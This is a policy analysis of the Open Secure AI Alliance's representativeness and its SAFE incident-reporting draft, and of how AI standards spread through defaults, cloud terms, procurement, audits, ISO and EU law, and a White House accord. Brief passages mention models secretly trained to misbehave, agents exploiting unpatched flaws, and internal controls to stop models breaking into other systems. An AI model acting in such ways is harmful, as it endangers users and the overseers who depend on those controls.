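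OpenAI and Google do not seem to have explained their absence in similar detail. Meta also did not join at launch and is not on Nvidia's updated list of partners, even though it publishes the Llama models.

Nvidia and Anthropic agree that people can misuse powerful open models, but disagree about whether the benefits to defenders outweigh the help to attackers. Amodei's objection that release is irreversible is serious for a model with dangerous skills. Nvidia is right that closed models can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. But the mandatory testing Amodei wants would be compatible with most of the alliance's work. A law could require tests before any developer released a powerful model, and defenders could still use the open models that passed.

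The companies that stayed out of the alliance are willing to work with its members on other projects. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which fixes vulnerabilities in critical open-source software through a shared response team and a single confidential disclosure process (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its backers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Techzine. Because Akrites repairs ordinary software, its backers don't have to agree about publishing model weights.

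### Similar industry bodies

Three other industry groups work on related problems. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on the most advanced models, the AI Alliance promotes open AI research and tools, and the Agentic AI Foundation manages shared software and specifications for agents.

| Body | Founders | Legal home | Who votes | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia and 36 others, 2026 | Linux Foundation, United States | No rules on its home page | SAFE draft, security tools |
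| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | US nonprofit | A board drawn from member companies | Issue briefs, technical reports, information sharing among members |
| AI Alliance | IBM and Meta, with more than 50 organisations, 2023 | US nonprofit | A governing board, with a technical oversight committee, as planned at launch | Open datasets, evaluation tools, guides |
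| Agentic AI Foundation | Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, 2025 | Linux Foundation, United States | Paying members; associates have no vote | Model Context Protocol, AGENTS.md, goose |

All four are legally based in the United States, and some companies belong to more than one. Microsoft, for example, helped found both the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance. The forum is the most likely of the four to write about dangerous capabilities and when to hold a model back, but its founders mostly sell closed models. Many companies with more experience of open models have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has no threshold for holding a model back.

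The Agentic AI Foundation gives the best idea of what membership in a Linux Foundation group can cost. In late 2025, it charged companies $350,000 for platinum membership if they already belonged to the Linux Foundation and $370,000 if they did not, with a limit of eight platinum members. Companies with fewer than 100 employees paid $5,000 or $10,000. Associate members had no vote or board seat, although everyone could use the community resources. If the Open Secure AI Alliance adopts similar rules, a small company that adapts open models will have to pay for a vote, and an individual may only be able to comment.

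The Agentic AI Foundation also began with specifications that developers were already using. When the Linux Foundation (2025) announced it in December 2025, its founding projects included the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Developers can follow both without joining the foundation. SAFE would be harder to adopt from outside because a reporting system works only if companies agree to report their failures.

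## Whether a US-led alliance can represent open-model developers worldwide

Companies are more likely to report their failures under SAFE if they helped to write its rules. A rough measure of how well a standards body represents the people its rules affect is whether they can join it, vote on the text, put their own problems on the agenda, see what the body decided and why, and appeal decisions they think are wrong.

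So far the Open Secure AI Alliance has been fairly open to foreign members, with partners from at least 13 countries besides the United States, and it has published its main draft for anyone to read. However, its home page gives no rules for voting, setting the agenda or appealing decisions, and most of the leading developers of open models are not members.

The Open Secure AI Alliance does not claim to speak for developers worldwide. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes a choice facing "the United States and its partners" and a mission to equip "defenders everywhere". An organisation can try to serve people without giving them a vote, and that may be enough when it provides free tools. Representation matters more when the organisation writes rules for others to follow, as with SAFE, or advises governments. The alliance offers members a chance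 to help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators.

### The WTO's six principles

The most widely accepted test of an international standard comes from trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base their product regulations on international standards. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that they keep some freedom over which standard to choose and how to use it. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count, but in 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for writing international standards. *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?* reproduces the principles in English and Chinese.

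| Principle | What a standards body should do | The alliance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make its work programme, drafts and results easy to find in every WTO country, and leave enough time for written comments | The SAFE draft is public, but the home page has no work programme or deadline for comments |
| Openness | Admit relevant bodies from every WTO country without discrimination, and let them take part at every stage | It invites companies, researchers and governments to join, but the home page has no admission rules |
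| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting arguments | The SAFE draft calls for neutral governance, but the home page has no voting rules |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to needs in different countries and, where possible, specify the result to achieve instead of the design to use | SAFE would apply equally to open and closed systems |
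| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies | It plans to work on shared standards with groups such as the Open Source Security Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation |
| Development dimension | Find practical ways to help developing countries take part | The home page offers no such help |

The preference for rules that specify results rather than designs matters for a group whose members sell security products. Developers can meet a requirement to prevent an agent under test from reaching the internet however they like. Requiring them to run the agent inside Nvidia's OpenShell would specify a design and give Nvidia an advantage over other suppliers.

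The six principles do not bind the alliance, because it is a private group, SAFE covers how companies run software rather than what they trade, and nobody has proposed it as an international standard. They are still a useful yardstick because governments that disagree about much else have accepted them. *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) calls the decision arguably the committee's most important in more than 20 years and examines how far negotiators adopted the principles in 260 regional trade agreements.

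An American body can in theory pass this test. Weiss (2016) argues that a standard is international because of how it was developed, whatever the body behind it is called. The article appeared on the website of ASTM, a private US standards organisation that benefits from this reading. EU law is narrower and recognises only three Geneva-based organisations, ISO, the IEC and the ITU, as international standards bodies. Even on Weiss's view, the alliance's standards would count as international only if its procedures met the test.

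The WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness principle in 2012, when it ruled on Mexico's challenge to American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the standard of an international dolphin conservation programme. The judges ruled that the programme was not an international standards body because new countries could join only if the existing members agreed unanimously to invite them. Mexico replied that the invitation was a formality, but the judges found that it had not proved this.

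The alliance has a public enrolment link and tripled its membership in about a week, so it may well accept almost everyone who applies. But if it turns down a Chinese developer, that developer has no published rule to rely on. The alliance could easily publish who decides on applications and on what grounds they can refuse one.

None of the six principles provides a right of appeal. Circular A-119, the US government policy on what kind of private standards federal agencies should prefer, requires a consensus standards body to have an appeals process, along with openness, balance, due process and consensus. If the alliance adopted SAFE without an appeals process, it would fall short of the US government's own definition as well as anything foreign developers might ask for.

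The development principle is the hardest to meet because a body can exclude people without any rule against them. The WTO text warns against leaving developing countries out "de facto". A team of three people in Nairobi who adapt a model for Swahili would have to give up something else to join a group that charges $5,000 a year, as the Agentic AI Foundation did for its smallest corporate members. They would also need someone with time to follow technical discussions in English. Letting small organisations vote without paying a fee and paying people to review drafts would help more than a general statement that everyone is welcome.

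### Fair procedure and good results

A fair procedure can produce a bad standard, since a committee with a delegate from every country might agree only on a rule so weak that nobody objects to it. Good standards can also come from unrepresentative groups. Hugging Face developed Safetensors without an international vote, and the format protects people opening files in Lima as well as in New York.

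The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, where people may accept a rule because they had a say in it, and output legitimacy, where they may accept it because it solves their problem. Which one matters more depends on what the alliance produces.

It is mostly enough to judge an optional tool by its results, because developers don't need a board seat to protect themselves from it. If they dislike Nvidia's Garak scanner, for example, they can use another one or change the code.

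SAFE is different because its members would accept duties, and people disagree about what a good result would be. Publishing a factual report after 30 days may seem slow to a hospital that runs the same software, and dangerously fast to a small company that has not yet fixed the flaw. A government outside the United States may think it should receive reports about incidents on its territory, not just observe without any control. Technical skill cannot settle these disputes, but a vote or a negotiation at least gives the losing side a reason to go along with the outcome.

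Speed is the best argument for a small group. The alliance published the SAFE draft eight days after launching, whereas a formal ISO standard usually takes about three years. Because open models improve so quickly, a rule that took three years to write could be out of date by the time it is published. This argument supports letting a few companies write the first draft, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide on the final text, because the alliance can collect votes from many countries in a few weeks once a draft exists.

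### Where the partners have their headquarters

Nvidia's updated list has 122 partners but does not include their locations. The table below assigns each one to the country of its main head office, regardless of where it is registered or its founders' nationality. A subsidiary or brand counts with its parent company. A company with head offices in two countries counts as non-US, which makes the alliance look slightly more international than a stricter rule would.

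| Head office | Partners | Names |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 92 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Hugging Face and 87 others |
| Europe | 12 | Canonical, Cloudsmith, ControlPlane, Ledger, Mistral, Nokia, Poolside, SAP, Siemens, Sonar, SUSE, Thales |
| Israel | 4 | Check Point, Dream Security, Echo, Zenity |
| South Korea | 3 | NAVER, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom |
| Japan | 2 | NTT, TrendAI |
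| Australia | 1 | Atlassian |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere |
| China | 1 | Lenovo |
| India | 1 | Infosys |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | G42 |
| Africa | 0 | |
| Latin America | 0 | |
| No clear head office | 4 | NEAR AI, OpenClaw, vLLM, VotalAI |

American organisations make up 75% of the list, or about 70% if six doubtful cases are counted as foreign. Amdocs, Elastic and JFrog are registered abroad but have their main offices in the United States, while Checkmarx, Dataiku and Snyk started abroad and later moved their headquarters there. The number of independent partners is slightly lower than 122 because the list includes Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, as well as IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

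The alliance had no Chinese members among its 37 founders, as The Next Web reported at the launch, but the later list includes Lenovo. The company is registered in Hong Kong and has major offices in Beijing and North Carolina. Lenovo mainly makes computers and servers, and its open models are not among the most used, but its membership shows that the alliance has no blanket ban on Chinese companies.

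Most of the 122 partners sell security, cloud services or business software, so the total reveals little about who makes open models. The nine developers that stand out in the figures on downloads, adaptations and use are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China; Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States; and Mistral in France. Only Nvidia and Mistral are partners. Microsoft and IBM, which publish the popular small models Phi and Granite, are also partners, and including them would bring the count to four out of eleven.

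Alibaba and Meta, the two most downloaded developers in the ATOM count, are not in the alliance. It is strongest among companies that secure and run models, and much weaker among those that train the most popular ones. This makes it better placed to write rules for running an agent than for testing a model before release.

Some of the foreign members develop models for languages other than English. NAVER and SK Telecom have published Korean models, G42 has helped develop the Arabic model Jais, and Cohere has published models covering dozens of languages. Two of the American partners, EleutherAI and Nous Research, began as online groups of volunteers, so they may understand hobbyists' problems better than a large company would, but they cannot vote on their behalf.

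The absence of any African or Latin American organisations is harder to explain than the absence of Chinese model developers. US export policy does not prevent most companies in Brazil, Kenya or Nigeria from joining. The more likely barriers are cost, time and the lack of an invitation, and the alliance could address all three.

### How US law limits participation

An organisation that wants foreign members may still have to restrict what they do. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. This immediately caused a problem for IEEE, an engineering association with members worldwide that publishes journals and writes technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. Moura (2019) explained in *A message from the IEEE President* that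 IEEE is registered in New York and must obey US law.

On 22 May, six days after the listing, IEEE asked its volunteers not to involve Huawei employees in the confidential review of papers, because an unpublished manuscript might contain technology that the new US rules covered. Chinese academics protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with one of IEEE's societies. The US government clarified the rules on 31 May, and IEEE (2019) lifted its restriction in a new statement on 2 June, 11 days after imposing it.

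Reports at the time overstated this as a ban on Huawei staff. IEEE's president later said in The Institute, its magazine for members, that the limit had been temporary and never a total ban. Huawei's employees had also kept their role in standards work. Wccftech's *Huawei’s IEEE Ban Will Still Allow Its Researchers To Submit Papers* quoted IEEE as saying they could remain members of its standards association, vote and attend meetings.

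US export rules generally do not apply to published technology, so much depended on whether the information was public. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, does most of its work on public mailing lists. When its contributors asked about Huawei, Livingood's *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* pointed to the rule on published information and advised anyone worried to consult a lawyer. The same rule covers manuscripts that authors send to reviewers with the intention of publishing them, which probably helps explain why IEEE could lift its restriction so quickly.

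IEEE may have been too cautious, but a nonprofit that might face penalties has good reason to exclude people before checking whether it must. The effect on the excluded engineers was the same as if the law had required their exclusion, and Chinese members learned that a decision in Washington could change their position in an international association within a week.

American companies were also unsure what they could say in meetings that Huawei attended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2020) responded to questions about sharing technology in standards groups with listed members. Companies could share published technology freely, but sharing unpublished technology could still require a licence. Some American companies participated less as a result, which gave Huawei more opportunity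 to shape the standards.

In June 2020, the bureau changed the rule to let companies release certain less sensitive technology to Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop a standard. The government presented this as a way to protect American leadership, so the exception existed mainly to benefit US companies. In 2022, the bureau extended it to all organisations on the Entity List and added some software and encryption technology. The exception covers voluntary standards that the participants intend to publish.

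This rule matters to the alliance because the Commerce Department added Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025. The listing does not prevent Z.ai from joining a standards discussion. American members could probably work with it on SAFE's public rules, such as how to define an incident or format a report.

Sharing SAFE's confidential reports would be more difficult. A member's first report might describe an unpatched flaw, along with the prompts and tools an agent used to exploit it. SAFE would plan to publish lessons from such reports but not all the details, so the standards exception might not cover the unpublished details. Z.ai could then help write the rules but be unable to see the evidence collected under them, even when the incident involved its own model. The alliance could reduce this problem by sending each developer a public or low-sensitivity summary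 of any fault in its model's weights.

### The Linux maintainers

Sanctions can restrict participation even when all the work is public. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, removed about a dozen people from the file that lists its maintainers. Most had links to Russia. The only reason he gave was "various compliance requirements", and he said they could return if they provided enough documentation.

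James Bottomley, another senior developer, gave a fuller explanation a few days later. The restriction applied to people whose employers were on a US Treasury sanctions list or belonged to a company on it. He apologised for how this had been handled and said the project could not ignore US law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States.

The Russian developers could still download Linux, use it and change their own copies, but they lost their official role in reviewing other people's changes and passing them on for inclusion in the main version. The open licence protected their access to the code but not their part in governing it. Likewise, an open licence for a model would let developers keep using it but would not protect their part in writing its standards.

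The Treasury's strictest sanctions go further than the Entity List. They generally forbid Americans to provide services to a listed company, so making the work public may not be enough to comply. The Next Web reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It also reported that the White House had accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its strictest list, the Linux Foundation might have to exclude it from the alliance even if every other member wanted it included.

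### What a new legal home changes

RISC-V, a specification for the basic instructions a computer chip can carry out, shows how a standards body can benefit from leaving the United States. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created it, and a foundation registered in Delaware took it over in 2015. The specification was open to anyone, and the foundation's members included many Chinese companies.

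In November 2019, a few months after Huawei's listing, the RISC-V Foundation said it would move to Switzerland. US restrictions had not yet affected its work, but its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world had said they would feel more comfortable if it were outside the United States. It completed the move in March 2020 under the name RISC-V International.

After the move, the organisation itself answered mainly to Swiss law. An American agency could no longer give it orders as easily as it could a Delaware nonprofit, so foreign companies had less reason to fear that it would suddenly have to suspend them. This mattered even though no restriction had yet taken effect, because companies invest in chip designs for many years and need to know that they will still have a say in the specification.

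US law continued to apply to the American members and to controlled American technology. In 2023, several members of Congress asked the Biden administration to restrict Americans from working on RISC-V with Chinese companies. Such a rule could have split the project even though it was registered in Switzerland. Neutral countries also impose sanctions. Switzerland adopted the EU's main sanctions against Russia in 2022, so being registered there would not have guaranteed that every Russian developer could take part.

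Moving an alliance to another country also leaves its voting rights, fees and choice of drafters unchanged. If the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to Geneva with its present partners, three-quarters of them would still be American, and its drafts would still be on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the alliance's transfer from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation, but both organisations are American.

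Relocation would make most sense if the alliance wanted to hold something that foreign members need continued access to, such as SAFE's incident records. It would bring little benefit for published tools, since people everywhere can keep their copies.

### Arguments that the alliance is open enough

The Linux Foundation takes comments on the SAFE draft from anyone and invites people to propose changes to the text directly. A developer in Lagos who thinks the definition of an incident is too narrow can propose a broader one without paying a fee or travelling to a meeting. Many formal standards bodies are less accessible because they charge for their documents or accept comments only through national committees.

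Public comment is weak because it comes after someone else has set the agenda. All five of SAFE's lead drafters have their headquarters in the United States. They decided, for instance, that SAFE would cover security incidents but not a model that gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa. A commenter can ask for a wider scope, but nobody has to answer. The alliance could largely fix this by publishing a reply to each substantive comment and letting non-members propose new topics.

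Where the discussion is hosted is a smaller problem. In 2019, GitHub restricted some services for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions, though it kept public projects available to them. Those users could probably have read and discussed a draft like SAFE, but their access depended on how an American company interpreted American law.

A more persuasive argument is that users in different countries often want the same thing. A bank in São Paulo and a bank in Chicago both want to know if an agent has leaked their customers' data, and would both benefit when someone finds hidden code in a model file. Companies such as Infosys and Lenovo have customers in many countries, so they have a commercial reason to pass on those customers' concerns. On technical security, this shared interest probably makes up for much of the imbalance in membership.

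A US-led alliance represents outside developers less well when a rule shifts costs or power. An American cloud provider may be happy with detailed logging because it already has the staff and storage, while a small host in Indonesia may have to raise its prices to pay for them. Companies that compete with Chinese developers could also gain from a standard that treated a model's country of origin as a risk in itself. The SAFE draft's published principles don't suggest such a standard, but a developer without a vote would have to trust the members not to add one later.

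Defenders of the alliance can also say that membership is voluntary. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed out, so a company's absence does not prove discrimination. Z.ai received no invitation at the launch, but it is unclear whether it or any other leading Chinese developer applied. They may have had little interest in joining, because the alliance grew out of a letter about American leadership in AI and Chinese companies have their own industry group, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed that group's safety commitments.

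If these companies chose to stay away, the alliance has treated them fairly, but it still cannot claim to speak for them. This matters most when it lobbies, because a regulator who hears from more than 120 organisations could easily mistake their position for the view of open-model developers in general. The alliance could avoid this by naming the developers who helped write each recommendation.

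The best evidence that a US foundation can share power with Chinese companies comes from LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation group, which hosts open-source AI projects. Its *Governing Board* list names Zhipeng Huang of Huawei as chairperson. Huawei, its American research company Futurewei, and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, hold three of the eight places on that list. A second list, *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff*, names IBM's Brad Topol as chairperson and shows the same three companies holding three of 11 places. Neither list is dated.

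Anni Lai of Futurewei, a Huawei company, and IBM's Arnaud Le Hors also co-chair the Generative AI Commons, the group behind the Model Openness Framework. Lai has helped lead the group while Huawei itself was on the Entity List. This is strong evidence that neither an alliance's US legal home nor an export listing automatically shuts Chinese companies out.

However, Huawei and ZTE have spent years in international standards work and employ staff for it, while a young company such as Moonshot may have nobody to send. LF AI & Data also deals mostly with software and documents that it intends to publish, so it avoids the legal difficulty of sharing confidential incident reports. The board lists include no representative of an African or Latin American organisation.

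That board has a seat for a representative of the general members, who speaks for companies without a seat of their own. The Open Secure AI Alliance could create similar seats for small companies, individual developers and regions with no partners. It could also offer seats to Alibaba and Z.ai, since Huawei's experience suggests that even a company on the Entity List can hold one.

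## How a standard written in one country comes to bind developers elsewhere

An alliance's standard can come to bind developers who had no vote on it. Suppose a small company in Bogotá sells hotels a booking agent built on a Qwen model, and a US-led group recommends that companies record every tool an agent uses, much as SAFE proposes for its members. At first, the company can ignore the recommendation. Then its software library starts creating the records by default, its cloud provider requires them, a hotel chain asks for them in a contract, and an insurer charges more without them. The company never agreed to the recommendation, but it would now have to give up customers to avoid following it. ISO may later turn the recommendation into an international standard, and a government may refer to that standard in law.

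Each of these channels can work without the others, and many practices spread through only one or two.

### Defaults in libraries and on hosting platforms

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for model weights, shows how far a default can spread a safety practice without legal force.

Developers who trained models with PyTorch, a popular library, used to save the weights with a Python tool called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it, so a stranger's model could install malware. Hugging Face released the Safetensors file format in 2022 to remove that risk. A Safetensors file has a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, so it contains nothing for the computer to execute. Safetensors files also load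 faster, which gave developers a reason to switch even if they never thought about security.

In 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code for Safetensors, a file format for model weights, and found no flaw that would let a file run hidden instructions. That November, Hugging Face made Safetensors the default for saving models in Transformers, its library for running and fine-tuning them. Anyone who saved a fine-tuned model in the usual way then produced a Safetensors file, even if they had never heard of the format. Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish their weights in Safetensors, although no law or contract requires them to.

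The Safetensors default came closer to a requirement in 2025. After researchers found a hole in PyTorch's protection against malicious pickle files, Transformers stopped opening pickle files with PyTorch versions older than 2.6, but still opened Safetensors files. Developers with older versions had to upgrade, convert their pickle files or use different software.

The spread of Safetensors seems to have done very little harm. Developers everywhere had the same problem, the format is free, and converting a file leaves the weights unchanged. Its spread also left room for a foreign alternative, GGUF, which came from a project started by the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov and is popular for running models on ordinary computers.

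Hugging Face ran an automatic service for converting old model files to the safetensors format, and in 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that attackers could have hijacked it to tamper with other people's models. The format also does not show whether someone has trained a model to misbehave, so a user may trust a "safe" file too much.

American control of the format matters little, because developers could keep using the current version whatever its owner did.

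A default that required a safety test would be more contentious. If Hugging Face refused to list a model without a passing score, developers would have to pay for testing and would disagree about which test to use. Those who objected could publish on ModelScope, but they would lose many potential users.

### Cloud providers' terms

A developer who cannot afford enough chips usually rents them from a cloud provider, whose terms of service may forbid certain uses or require certain protections. The provider can change those terms without asking the developer.

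Cloud providers can also add their own safeguards to other companies' models. Microsoft ran its own safety evaluations on DeepSeek-R1 before offering it on its cloud in January 2025, and applied its content filters by default. DeepSeek had no say in this because its licence lets anyone host the model. A customer in Jakarta who used Microsoft's version was therefore using a Chinese model filtered by an American company's definition of harmful content.

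Providers may soon be able to check compliance automatically. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a standard for producing verifiable evidence about an AI agent while it runs. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Abu Dhabi research institute TII developed TRACE and gave it to the Linux Foundation. If large cloud providers started to demand this evidence, a small host whose equipment could not produce it might lose business even if its security was good.

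Developers can leave a hosting provider more easily if they use an open model, because they can move the weights to Alibaba's cloud or to a computer in their office. Developers who build a product on a closed model usually cannot take the model with them.

### Government and corporate procurement

A buyer has no legal authority over a foreign developer, but it can refuse to buy. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) calls this influence the government's "power of the purse", as opposed to its power to pass laws.

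In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documentation such as model cards, so a company could now need a model card to sell to the government. The requirement applies to the seller, who may pass it on to the model's developer. An American contractor whose product runs on a Mistral model would have to get the documentation from Mistral or write it without knowing exactly how Mistral trained the model.

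Government procurement can spread a national standard abroad, as it has with encryption. US agencies can buy only encryption products that have passed tests under FIPS 140, a federal standard, so foreign manufacturers, including Samsung and Huawei, have paid for the tests. In 2006, ISO and the IEC published an international standard based on FIPS 140, and the current version of FIPS 140 refers to that international standard.

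Procurement rules have less effect on people who give models away. A hobbyist in Hanoi who publishes a fine-tuned model has no customer to satisfy, but a company that puts the model in a product does.

### Audits and insurance

Auditors need written criteria to check a company against, and they tend to reuse criteria that clients already know. SOC 2, a report on how well a company protects data, follows criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Software companies in many countries pay for a SOC 2 report because large customers ask for one, even where no law requires it. Big audit firms have offices around the world, so a checklist they develop for an American client can soon be used in Singapore.

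Insurers can refuse to cover a company or charge it more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in San Francisco wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and links it to audits and insurance. An insurer has a strong reason to choose rules that work, because it pays when they fail. But insurers have little data on losses caused by AI agents, so the first rules will involve some guesswork. The rules may also reflect the cost of American lawsuits, which would make them a poor fit for a company whose customers are all in Colombia.

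### Adoption as a formal standard

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. The American body, ANSI, runs the committee's secretariat, which manages drafts and ballots but gives ANSI no extra vote.

1. A national body or another authorised organisation proposes a standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least five must agree to provide experts.
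2. The experts write a draft in a working group. National bodies nominate them, but many work for companies.
3. Members comment on the draft, and the experts revise it until no important objection remains unresolved or the committee decides that support is broad enough.
4. National bodies vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count.
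5. If the text needs technical changes after that, they vote again under the same rule.

Companies can influence a draft standard through the experts they send to national committees. A multinational can do this in many countries at once, so it can have a lot of influence even though each country has only one vote. Industry groups can also become official liaisons, which lets them submit text and comments but not vote.

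JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, has a faster route that lets approved organisations submit an existing specification directly for a vote. The Linux Foundation has used this route through an affiliate, the Joint Development Foundation. Its OpenChain specification for managing open-source licences became an ISO/IEC standard in 2020, and SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, followed in 2021. The Open Secure AI Alliance could try the same with SAFE's reporting format.

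Microsoft's format for Office documents shows that the voting rule can force a standard's supporters to make changes, but can't protect a minority of countries that still object. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted the format through a similar fast track. In September 2007, 17 of 32 participating members (53%) voted for it, and 18 of all 69 votes (26%) were against. Support was well below the required level, and opposition was slightly above the limit. After revisions, the format passed in March 2008 with 24 of 32 participating members in favour and 10 of 71 votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and the IEC rejected their appeals.

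Formal adoption also makes a standard harder for governments to ignore because of the World Trade Organization's rules on product regulations.

### Citation in European law

The European Union has a formal procedure for giving a voluntary standard legal effect. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that covers particular requirements in a law. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

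The citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A standard without a citation has no such effect. This is sensible because standards bodies could in theory adopt a standard that was "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as adamleonsmith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

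Companies can still prove compliance in another way, but they have to assemble the evidence themselves. A Brazilian company that sells recruitment software in Europe will often find it cheaper to follow the cited standard, even if the company had no part in writing it.

The EU has cited its first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. DeepSeek does not have to follow EN 18286 just to publish a model's weights. But a company that builds a hiring tool on a DeepSeek model will need to show how it manages quality, and may have to ask DeepSeek for information.

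Most of the other standards are unfinished. Three CEN-CENELEC drafts went to national bodies for comment in May 2026: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging. The cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027 and the logging standard in May 2027. If the Commission cites the logging standard, the Bogotá company's optional records could become the easiest way to meet a legal duty for any high-risk product it sells in Europe.

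These standards were first due in April 2025, according to a Council of the EU presentation. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. Comments from that round will have to wait for the next version, so a small country that spots a problem may see the standard published without a fix.

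The EU has also postponed the legal duties, partly to give companies time to get the standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

American companies take part in the European process too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the standards bodies' AI work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

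European standards also apply beyond the EU. CEN's members in the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey generally have to adopt them as national standards and withdraw any that conflict.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed a voluntary agreement on the safety of the most advanced models. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

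- internal controls to monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees this as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

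The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the White House said each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

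Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The January deadline is for internal standards, so each of the six companies could write a different one.

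The accord fits closed models better than open ones. All the signatories except Anthropic have published open models, but none can monitor a copy running on someone else's computer. They could apply the controls during training and before release, but after release only to the copies they host themselves.

### How the accord's standards could spread abroad

The accord commits only its six signatories, so its effect on foreign developers has to be inferred. Audits seem the most likely way for the standard to spread. The auditors will have to develop methods for checking the controls, and they could then sell the same service to Mistral in Paris or NAVER in South Korea. Customers who have seen an audit report from Google might start to expect one from its foreign competitors.

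Cloud terms and software defaults could spread the standard faster, but through fewer companies. Google could require its cloud customers to use some of the controls, and Nvidia could build them into its software. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could also change what developers see when they upload a model. Microsoft and Amazon, which run the two largest cloud businesses, have not signed.

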